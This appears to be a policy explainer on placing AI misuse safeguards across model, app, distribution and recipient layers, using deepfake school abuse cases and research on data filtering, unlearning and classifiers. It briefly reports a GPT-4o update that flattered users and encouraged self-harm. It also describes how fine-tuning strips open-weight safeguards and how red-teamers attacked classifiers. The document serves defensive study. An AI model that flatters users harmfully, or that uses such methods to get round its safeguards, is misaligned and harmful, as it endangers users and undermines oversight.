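# Where to place AI safeguards when the spread of outputs cannot be seen

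## The four places a safeguard can sit, and who can see what

Safeguards against AI misuse make it harder to harm someone with an AI system, or limit the damage once somebody has tried. For example, a developer might leave certain images out of a model's training data, or a bank clerk might call a customer before releasing a large transfer. Many safeguards work only if someone can see a request, an output or a message. But a messaging company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, and a model's developer cannot see the requests or outputs when people download the model and run it on their own machines.

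A safeguard can sit in any of four places, or layers. The model layer covers safeguards that developers build into a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its training data before release. The interface layer covers checks by whoever runs the app or website through which people use a model. The distribution layer covers measures taken by the hosting sites, app stores and messaging services that pass on models, apps or content. The recipient layer covers safeguards that serve the person, device or institution that receives the content or acts on it.

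### One set of images, from model to classroom

In 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, told police that fake nude pictures of their daughters were going around in WhatsApp groups. A youth court in Badajoz later convicted 15 schoolboys on 20 counts of creating child abuse material and put them on probation for a year, Scottish Legal News reported in *Spain*. According to Futurism, the boys took the girls' faces from social media profiles and used AI applications to put them on naked bodies, and the pictures spread through four schools in two group chats. The applications would have worked equally well with a class photograph.

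Somebody first had to train a model that could draw a convincing naked body. That developer could have left nude photographs out of the training data, or tried to suppress the ability afterwards with one of the "unlearning" methods that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers. The developer made this choice before any boy in Almendralejo opened an app, and could not have known about these girls.

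The next place for a safeguard was the application. If it sent each photograph to a company's server, that company held the girl's picture, the request to undress her and the finished nude, and could have refused the job. If a boy ran a downloaded model on a computer at home, no company held any of it. A safeguard can also sit with whoever distributes the app. At Radnor High School in Pennsylvania, 404 Media reported, a student spent $250 on a subscription to an app from Apple's App Store and allegedly used it to make sexual images of five classmates. Apple was able to inspect and remove that app, but a store sees only the purchase, not the photographs the buyer puts into the app.

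WhatsApp then carried the Spanish pictures but could not see them, so only the members of the two groups could. To Vima reported a survey in which researchers concluded that only fellow students can effectively alert the authorities, because the images sit in private group chats or in apps whose messages disappear. Adults may never find the evidence. In Louisiana, a 13-year-old girl and her friends asked a school counsellor and then a sheriff's deputy for help with fake nudes of themselves. The pictures had spread on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after viewing, and the principal doubted that they existed, Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Deletion works differently from encryption, but it leaves a school in much the same position, unable to see the pictures.

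Almendralejo was an early case but far from a rare one. A map by Indicator and Wired links to reports of 88 school incidents in 28 countries, with more than 640 affected children. This is an undercount, since many of the reports give no number. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit fakes within the past year. It projects this figure from what children said in household surveys, which covered about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. Similar cases were still occurring in August 2026, when pupils aged 12 to 16 in Portugal were sharing such images in school WhatsApp groups, according to the OECD's *Portuguese Teens Use AI to Create and Share Fake Nude Images of Peers* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.

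### A pipeline for propaganda, and what it leaves out

The idea of following misuse from model to audience comes from work on propaganda. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) identified four requirements for running a covert persuasion campaign with a language model. The operator needs a capable model to exist (a stage they call model construction), reliable access to it (model access), accounts and channels for spreading its output (content dissemination), and an audience that the output can sway (belief formation). Defenders can interfere at each stage.

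Model construction corresponds to the model layer. Model access spans two layers: the interface layer applies when a person uses a model through somebody's service, and the distribution layer applies when they download it from a hosting site. Content dissemination belongs mostly to the distribution layer, but Goldstein and colleagues also include steps that bodies relying on public comments take to protect themselves from floods of machine-written ones, which are recipient measures. Belief formation falls within the recipient layer, which is broader because it also covers measures unrelated to belief, such as a laboratory supplier turning down an order.

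They judge each measure by its technical feasibility, its social feasibility (whether one party can act alone and has a reason to), its downside risks and its impact. In their example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would end the problem, but nobody can do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves far less.

Goldstein and colleagues covered only text and influence operations, and other kinds of harm differ in several ways. A propagandist needs a large audience, and a rule that every account must belong to a real human makes it harder to reach one through a thousand fake accounts. A boy in a class group chat has a real account and all the audience he wants. Belief also matters less to him, because a fake nude can humiliate a girl in front of people who know it is fake, although two-thirds of the students in the survey that To Vima reported said they would probably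 mistake a realistic picture for a real one. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon may skip dissemination altogether by keeping the answer to themselves.

The study mentions encryption briefly, as one limit of having platforms and AI companies identify AI content together: this "may not work in encrypted channels". In the school cases, encrypted channels are the norm. The study is more definite about open models. Its summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, predicts that propagandists would turn to open-source alternatives even if companies kept the most advanced models private. Such displacement, the movement of blocked users to another tool or channel, can undercut a safeguard at any layer.

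### What encryption and open weights hide

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the intended recipients read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the text, picture or video into ciphertext that only the recipients' devices can unscramble, and the company's servers pass it along. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) say the core requirement is that neither the service provider nor any other third party can read the communication.

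End-to-end encryption protects a message only until it is delivered. As the essay *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* explains, it isn't meant to stop a participant from taking a screenshot, pasting a message elsewhere or handing over the phone. So a classmate can show a picture to a teacher, or report it to the messaging company, without compromising anyone else's privacy. Software on the phone could also check content before encryption or after decryption, a much-disputed proposal known as client-side scanning.

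An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, lists loss of visibility first among its misuse risks. After release, the developer cannot monitor use, notice patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. This can remove its refusals, and one person can then share the altered copy with everyone else. Similar methods can remove the labels that mark output as AI-made. The developer also cannot recall the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person can find the model elsewhere or may already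 have a copy.

A company that offers an open-weight model through a website can still see what its customers do with it, just as it could with its own model. Use is hidden when people run the model locally. Some models are small enough to run on a home computer, but Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so they expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors.

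Since a model can be hosted or local and a channel open or encrypted, there are four situations to consider.

| Situation | Model developer sees | App or model host sees | Service carrying the content sees | Recipients see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, open channel | Use on its own servers; little if another firm hosts the model | Requests, uploaded photographs, outputs, accounts | The content, who posted it, how far it spreads | The content and usually the sender |
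| Hosted model, encrypted channel | Use on its own servers; little if another firm hosts the model | Requests, uploaded photographs, outputs, accounts | Accounts and some traffic data; content only if a participant reports it | The content and usually the sender |
| Local open-weight model, open channel | Nothing after the download | No such party exists | The content, who posted it, how far it spreads; perhaps no AI label | The content and usually the sender |
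| Local open-weight model, encrypted channel | Nothing after the download | No such party exists | Accounts and some traffic data; content only if a participant reports it | The content and usually the sender |

Encrypting the channel does not reduce what a model's host can see. A nudification service that receives a girl's photograph can refuse to process it whether the customer means to post the result publicly or send it over WhatsApp. The exception is private inference, in which the operator of a hosted model cannot read the prompts or answers. But even a host that sees every request knows little about its purpose. Tse and colleagues call providers' view of downstream use narrow. For example, a request for a warm letter to an elderly widow looks the same whether it comes from a nephew or a swindler.

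When someone generates content with a local model and sends it over an encrypted channel, only that person and the recipients see it. Everyone else has to act beforehand, on the model or the app, or wait for a recipient to report it.

### Recognising what one can see

A party with access to content still has to pick out the harmful material. Hash matching does this for files already known to be illegal. A program reduces each file to a short string, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal files. Some kinds of hash change completely if a single pixel changes, while others change little when an image is resized or recompressed.

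*Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* says that scanning for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires no AI, but finding new images takes machine learning. A newly generated image isn't on any list of known images, so hash matching will miss a nude that a boy generated this morning until somebody reports it and the keepers of a list add it.

For unknown content, the tool is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to estimate how likely a file or message is to belong to some category. The operator picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. This can produce false alarms, where innocent content is flagged, and misses, where harmful content gets through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

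When a classifier looks for something rare, its false alarms can far outnumber its correct flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 images in every million on a service are illegal, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It catches 90 illegal images and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged image in twelve is illegal. In general, if *p* is the share of content that is illegal, *c* the share of illegal content caught and *f* the share of innocent content flagged, the proportion of correct flags is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can make most flags wrong. False alarms matter less if a flag only blurs a picture and adds a warning, which is a minor nuisance to an innocent user, than if it triggers a report to the police.

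### When the harm is complete

A safeguard can prevent a harm only if it acts before the harm is complete. After that it can stop the damage from growing or help the victim.

An image is CSAM as soon as it is made, whether or not anyone shares it. UNICEF counts sexualised images of children made or altered with AI as CSAM, wants governments to criminalise creating them as well as distributing them, and holds that a child is directly victimised when someone uses the child's image in this way. Prevention therefore has to come from the model, the interface, or the sites and stores that supply models and apps. A messaging service that detects the picture in transit is too late to prevent its creation, though it may still stop more people from seeing it. Distribution still matters, and in 2025 Spain's data protection agency fined a distributor of the Almendralejo images €2,000, according to Ara's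 *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025).

It is harder to say when the harm from a fake nude of an adult is complete. A woman may well feel wronged by a picture that exists only on a stranger's laptop, and a legislature can reasonably agree with her. But the exposure, harassment and job loss begin when the picture reaches other people, so it makes sense to treat the harm as complete when the picture is shared. Distribution and recipient measures then have a chance to prevent harm rather than only contain it. In an encrypted group, however, the first share already does harm, and a member who reports the image or refuses to forward it can prevent only further sharing.

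Scams and propaganda do no harm until somebody believes the message, and a scam victim usually loses no money until they also pay. The recipient layer can therefore still prevent the whole harm, even when the scammer used a local model and an encrypted chat. For example, a relative can call back on a known number, or a bank can hold the transfer. For synthetic media, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists media literacy, disclosure of synthetic content, real-time detection and correction notices. An encrypted service can't detect synthetic content because it has no access to the messages, but people can still be taught what to doubt.

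Making a weapon or breaking into a computer takes a further step after the model has answered, such as ordering DNA or logging in to a network. Another party can see that step even if the model's output was encrypted or the model ran locally. The same report's examples of safeguards include screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, customer identity checks, multi-factor authentication, network segmentation and offline backups. It also acknowledges that there is little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats.

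These late checks matter more once a capable model is public. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the misuse risk from releasing the weights of highly cyber-capable models "persistent and irreversible". It also considers the lag between closed and open models somewhat useful, because defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare before similar capabilities appear without the same safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It also links powerful downloadable models to many misuse incidents.

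## Deciding what to build into a model before its weights are released

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI, which ran the model on its own servers, put the old version back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone finds a fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but every existing copy stays as it is until its owner replaces it.

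A developer can ship an open-weight model with a separate filter that screens requests and answers. The filter helps honest businesses that build on the model and prevents some accidental misuse, but anyone with the weights can switch it off. A safeguard against a determined user has to be built into the weights and still work after fine-tuning. Before release, the developer therefore has to decide what to leave out of the training data, what to train into the model, how to test the result, and whether and how to publish the weights. Safeguards in the weights don't reduce users' privacy, because they work without anyone reading a prompt, photograph or message.

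### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Later training can teach it to refuse a question, but the answer usually stays in the weights. Data filtering removes the relevant documents before pretraining starts, so the model never learns the answer.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI and at AISI, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, the researchers used facts about virology and laboratory technique that overlap with what a weapon-maker would need. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics, and the first stage of the filter searched the training data for those terms. About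 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. The rest could then go to a second stage, a classifier that separated documents about the hazardous topics from those that only mentioned a pathogen in passing. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training took.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They trained one on the unfiltered data. When filtering data for the others, they chose to remove too much rather than too little. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the main collection. For a milder version, they used the classifier to let some innocent documents back in during the final phase of training.

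The researchers measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

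They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Before any tampering, the two performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the harder version. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of fine-tuning on text chosen to restore the missing knowledge (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples). That is more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, so an honest company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own work could remove the safeguard without meaning to.

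Filtering does not stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the model each question with its summary. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, which is a reason to use both methods, but no defence they tried worked when an attacker combined supplied text with fine-tuning. They add that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, and that nobody had tested whether the same is true of models.

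Running 10,000 steps costs an attacker very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take under $100 of computing, provided that the attacker already has suitable text to train on and knows how to do it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect data to be the main obstacle, since the harmless test material alone cost its makers over $200,000, but say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to the harm it can do.

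Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment shows that leaving data out of training gives little protection against an attacker who has that data. They trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training set. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, though most of the loss was on a single family of viruses. When the team fine-tuned the largest model on the missing proteins, its performance recovered at a cost of at most about $80. Only one person has to pay this, because that person can share the altered copy.

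Finer filtering might make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If a document about a football club contains two sentences on a player's surgery, their method hides those sentences from training and keeps the rest. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the old worry that a model must know about a danger in order to refuse to discuss it.

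Results from the companies' own models are more mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that implementation details matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed. The public therefore learns very little from a developer's announcement that it "filtered the training data" unless the developer also reports what the model still knows and how much fine-tuning brings the rest back.

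### Training in resistance

Many developers would rather modify a finished model than train a new one. Unlearning trains the finished model to perform badly on a chosen topic while keeping its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training also simulates attacks during training, which is meant to help the safeguard survive them.

Neither has held up well in outside tests. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim such defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result under independent attack is several hundred steps, and many methods fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

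Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of these in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (full and convincing help). They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since an incompetent model is less of a threat even if it agrees to everything. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. These results leave no good reason to count a refusal as protection once the weights are public. However, this was a test of refusals, and a filtered model that agrees to help may still lack the facts.

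Teaching a model falsehoods has not worked either, at least on a large scale. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with wrong information and mixed the results into the training data. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous topics, perhaps because the fake papers still familiarised them with the subject.

A newer idea is to suppress the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

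| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack took about 2 million tokens of training with suppression, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after the fact added almost nothing at any size. But 2 million tokens is a tiny amount of training. Filtering alone failed here after about 100,000 tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 300 million. The models here were smaller, and Glarou and Jaggi measured how well they predicted medical text in general, whereas O'Brien and colleagues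 asked about specialised facts. Resistance figures from different tests can't be compared directly, so a developer who quotes one should say what counted as recovery.

A developer may also want to keep the dangerous knowledge available to some users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained it so that what it learned from virology papers, for example, went mostly into one module. Deleting that module before release leaves a model much like one that never saw the papers, while a vetted laboratory could use the complete version on the developer's servers. In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, deletion resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, while an unlearning method resisted it less well. When they removed the labels from half the training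 data, since real data might be only partly labelled, the modules isolated the knowledge better than filtering did.

The work is preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in its production models. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the cut-down versions fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the forbidden subjects, but they still improved at those subjects in absolute terms. A favourable trend in these studies therefore does not guarantee that a much larger filtered model will be safe.

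### What an image model should never see

Developers of image models have reason to clean their training data regardless of tamper resistance, because some of the data is illegal. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images on which developers had trained popular image generators. Thiel found over 3,000 entries that probably linked to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it, removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations, and published the cleaned version in August 2024.

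Developers can look for such images with hash matching and classifiers. In 2024 companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI signed up to child-safety principles from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, and the group All Tech Is Human. The companies committed to finding, removing and reporting CSAM in their training data.

They also committed to dealing with a less obvious risk, which comes from lawful pictures. An image model can combine things that never appeared together in its training data. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, and a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may likewise be able to produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none. Because removing every illegal image would not prevent this, the developer also has to keep images of children and sexual content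 out of the same training set, by removing one or the other.

For a general-purpose image model, it is usually better to drop sexual content than images of children, which families, teachers and illustrators want for many innocent reasons. Dropping sexual content would also have made the model less useful to the boys in Almendralejo. However, it makes the model worse at life drawing, some medical illustration and lawful adult material, and some users will not accept that. When Stability AI filtered explicit images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, many people kept using version 1.5.

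Fine-tuning can restore capabilities that the developer removed. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. All the resistance figures above come from text or protein models, so they don't show how long a filtered image model would resist fine-tuning. There is some reason for pessimism about adult nudity in particular, because training data for it is easy to find, whereas a scarcity of data might slow down someone trying to make a weapon. Filtering still means that the model can't produce such images when it is released, and that anyone who wants them has to do extra work or find an altered copy on a hosting site.

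Criminal law limits how developers can test whether the filtering worked. A tester can find out whether a model can write malware by asking it to, but doing the same for CSAM would mean making some, which is a crime in Britain, the United States and many other countries even when the purpose is safety. Developers can instead check separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children, and treat a model that does both as dangerous. This precaution is sensible but indirect, and it can't show whether a particular safeguard prevents the combination.

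In November 2025 the UK government proposed a way round this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The amendment would protect only authorised testers, so a developer elsewhere, or one in Britain without authorisation, should not attempt the direct test.

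### Estimating the worst case

A developer learns little about what people will be able to do with an open-weight model by testing it only as released. The developer has to estimate what a skilled and well-funded user could do with the model after removing its safeguards and training it further.

OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, as an attacker might. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it for cybersecurity on contests in which players break into practice systems. They then compared it with other open and closed models. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the larger model did not reach "High" capability (the level at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards)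 even after this training, and on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to matching the fine-tuned model without any special training. The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, according to the conference version of the paper.

These fine-tuning tests are much better evidence than a list of requests that the model refuses. OpenAI also showed an early draft to outside reviewers, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR (2025) examined only the method of the tests, and did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. An attack can only show the minimum danger a model poses, because a more skilled attacker, or the same one with better tools, may draw more dangerous capabilities from the same weights.

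The comparison with existing models also needs care. A release adds little risk if anyone can already download an equally capable model, and Tse and colleagues recommend such comparisons in their open-weight framework. But they also warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looked acceptable. If each developer compares its model with the last release, the accepted level of risk rises a little each time. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, used alongside the comparison, would prevent this.

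As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Tse and colleagues regard these tests as a necessary step. They want developers to also consider other kinds of tampering, and to repeat the tests whenever the training data, the model's design or its access to tools changes materially. They also advise estimating, before training begins, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, because that gap grows with model size.

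### Deciding whether and how to release

Tse and colleagues use the test results to sort models into three zones, which guide the release decision. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict the release or make it gradual. In the red zone, the model does something unacceptable, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

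The framework's boundaries depend on the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could absorb the harm. A country whose DNA suppliers screen their orders can tolerate a more knowledgeable model than one whose suppliers don't. Tse and colleagues want the dangerous zones to begin at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of an open-weight model can't watch or close accounts. They don't give numbers and leave the decision to an overall judgement, so two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and reach different answers.

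For yellow-zone models, the main tool is staged release. The developer might first let a few vetted researchers test the model, then offer it to the public through its own servers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming has come up. Each stage lets the developer observe unexpected uses and fix problems while it still can. Staging also gives defenders time to prepare, for example by using a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair their own systems first. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. The company cited the model's dual-use risks and gave it to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct, and it does not show what the partners found or whether the delay prevented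 any harm.

Unlike the other measures here, staging a release slightly reduces privacy. Vetted testers have to identify themselves, and the developer can see what early users do with the model while it runs only on the developer's servers.

Some technical options fall between releasing a model's weights and withholding them, but none is ready to replace an ordinary release. A developer can keep some layers of the model on its own server and let users run the rest, but this slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Tying a model to approved hardware would require special equipment. Casper and colleagues say that encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with the developer's cooperation works for models with tens of millions of parameters, but those are thousands of times too small.

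Whatever the route, the developer should publish its test results and describe what it filtered. It can also put a watermark in the weights to give investigators some chance of recognising copies later. Official rules already include parts of this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest open models should evaluate them, attack them in tests and report serious incidents.

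Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company may freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They propose common tiers of openness, with access widening as developers demonstrate safety. Without some such agreement, holding back a model may only send users to a competitor. It still gains time if no equally capable model is available, which can be the case for months with the most capable models.

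### Which harms are worth filtering for

Filtering pretraining data works best for precise knowledge that comes from a limited body of specialist writing. O'Brien and colleagues contrast that knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests, which need no particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text but can learn a laboratory protocol only from text that describes it.

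A developer can't filter persuasion out of a model's training data without making the model write badly, because no set of documents teaches only that skill. A model that can write a charity appeal, a wedding speech and a letter of condolence can also write to a lonely widow on behalf of a swindler. Protection against scams and propaganda therefore has to come mostly from the other layers of safeguards.

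Hacking lies somewhere in between, because someone who defends a network needs to know how attackers get in. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The separation is imperfect even in biology. Suppressing medical knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's models also made them somewhat worse at biology questions, and filtering with O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed many harmless papers. A narrower filter would keep those papers, but Casper and colleagues report that filtering holds up better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic within one. So the developer has to give up more useful knowledge to get a more durable safeguard, which may be worthwhile for virology in a general-purpose chatbot but not in a model meant for hospitals.

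Models that are already public limit what these safeguards can achieve. Filtering a new image model doesn't change Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a boy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate can use the older model. For biological weapons or advanced hacking, older models may not be good enough for what an attacker wants, so what goes into the next model matters more. If a developer can filter for only a few things, it should start with dangerous knowledge that earlier open models lack, and with CSAM, which it has no right to use in any case.

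## Checking use where people reach the model

A service that hosts a model has to handle content in readable form, so its interface is the last place where anyone besides the sender and the recipients can examine that content before it enters an encrypted chat. It is also the only place where anyone else can see the request. The request can leave little doubt that a nude picture is abusive when the picture alone might be taken for lawful art, for example when a user uploads a school portrait and asks the model to undress the girl in it.

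Sometimes two companies each see part of how a model is used. If one company's app passes customers' requests to a model hosted by another, the app company knows who the customers are, while the host may see only requests from one business account. The host can refuse a request or cut off the whole app, but usually only the app company can ban a single customer.

### From sign-up to refusal

A service can start by asking who the customer is. Anyone can create a new email address in a minute, but a phone number, payment card or identity document is harder to replace, so asking for one makes a later ban harder to get around. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, recounts that OpenAI also required early users of its GPT-3 model to describe what they wanted it for. The company dropped its waiting list for GPT-3 after about eighteen months,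 and the one for its image generator DALL·E 2 after five.

Age checks matter for fake nudes because so many of the culprits are schoolchildren. Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer truthfully. Checking an identity document or estimating age from a selfie works better, but every adult then has to give the company a document or a picture of their face, which it might leak. Charging money is a poor substitute for an age check, as the Radnor High School student with the $250 subscription showed.

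The next check is on the prompt. A list of banned words is easy to run, but it misses rephrased requests and blocks innocent ones, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. A classifier can assess the whole request. In an image service, it can also estimate whether the upload shows a real person, whether that person might be a child, and whether the requested edit would remove their clothes.

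An output classifier then checks what the model produces before the customer receives it, and can catch harmful content that the prompt did not openly ask for. It can stop a text answer halfway through. It can also withhold an image that is CSAM, but only after the company's own server has made it, so the prompt check is more valuable for CSAM.

### How well deployed classifiers work

Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding classifiers for prompts and answers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 conversations. Most of the people affected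 by these extra refusals probably had no interest in weapons.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a replacement that needs less computing power. The researchers had found that some attacks got past the older system because the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. The new classifier reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it.

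To save computing, Cunningham and colleagues put a check that needs very little computation in front of a more demanding one. The first check, a linear probe, uses numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Smoothing over neighbouring words keeps a single alarming term from triggering a refusal. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a specially trained version of a small Claude model, and the system based its decision on both scores. Cunningham and colleagues say OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier looks for a dangerous topic rather than for signs of an attack.

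Anthropic had testers attack each version and try to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious failure when a method worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures | Attempts | Real queries refused |
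|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, prompt and answer read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

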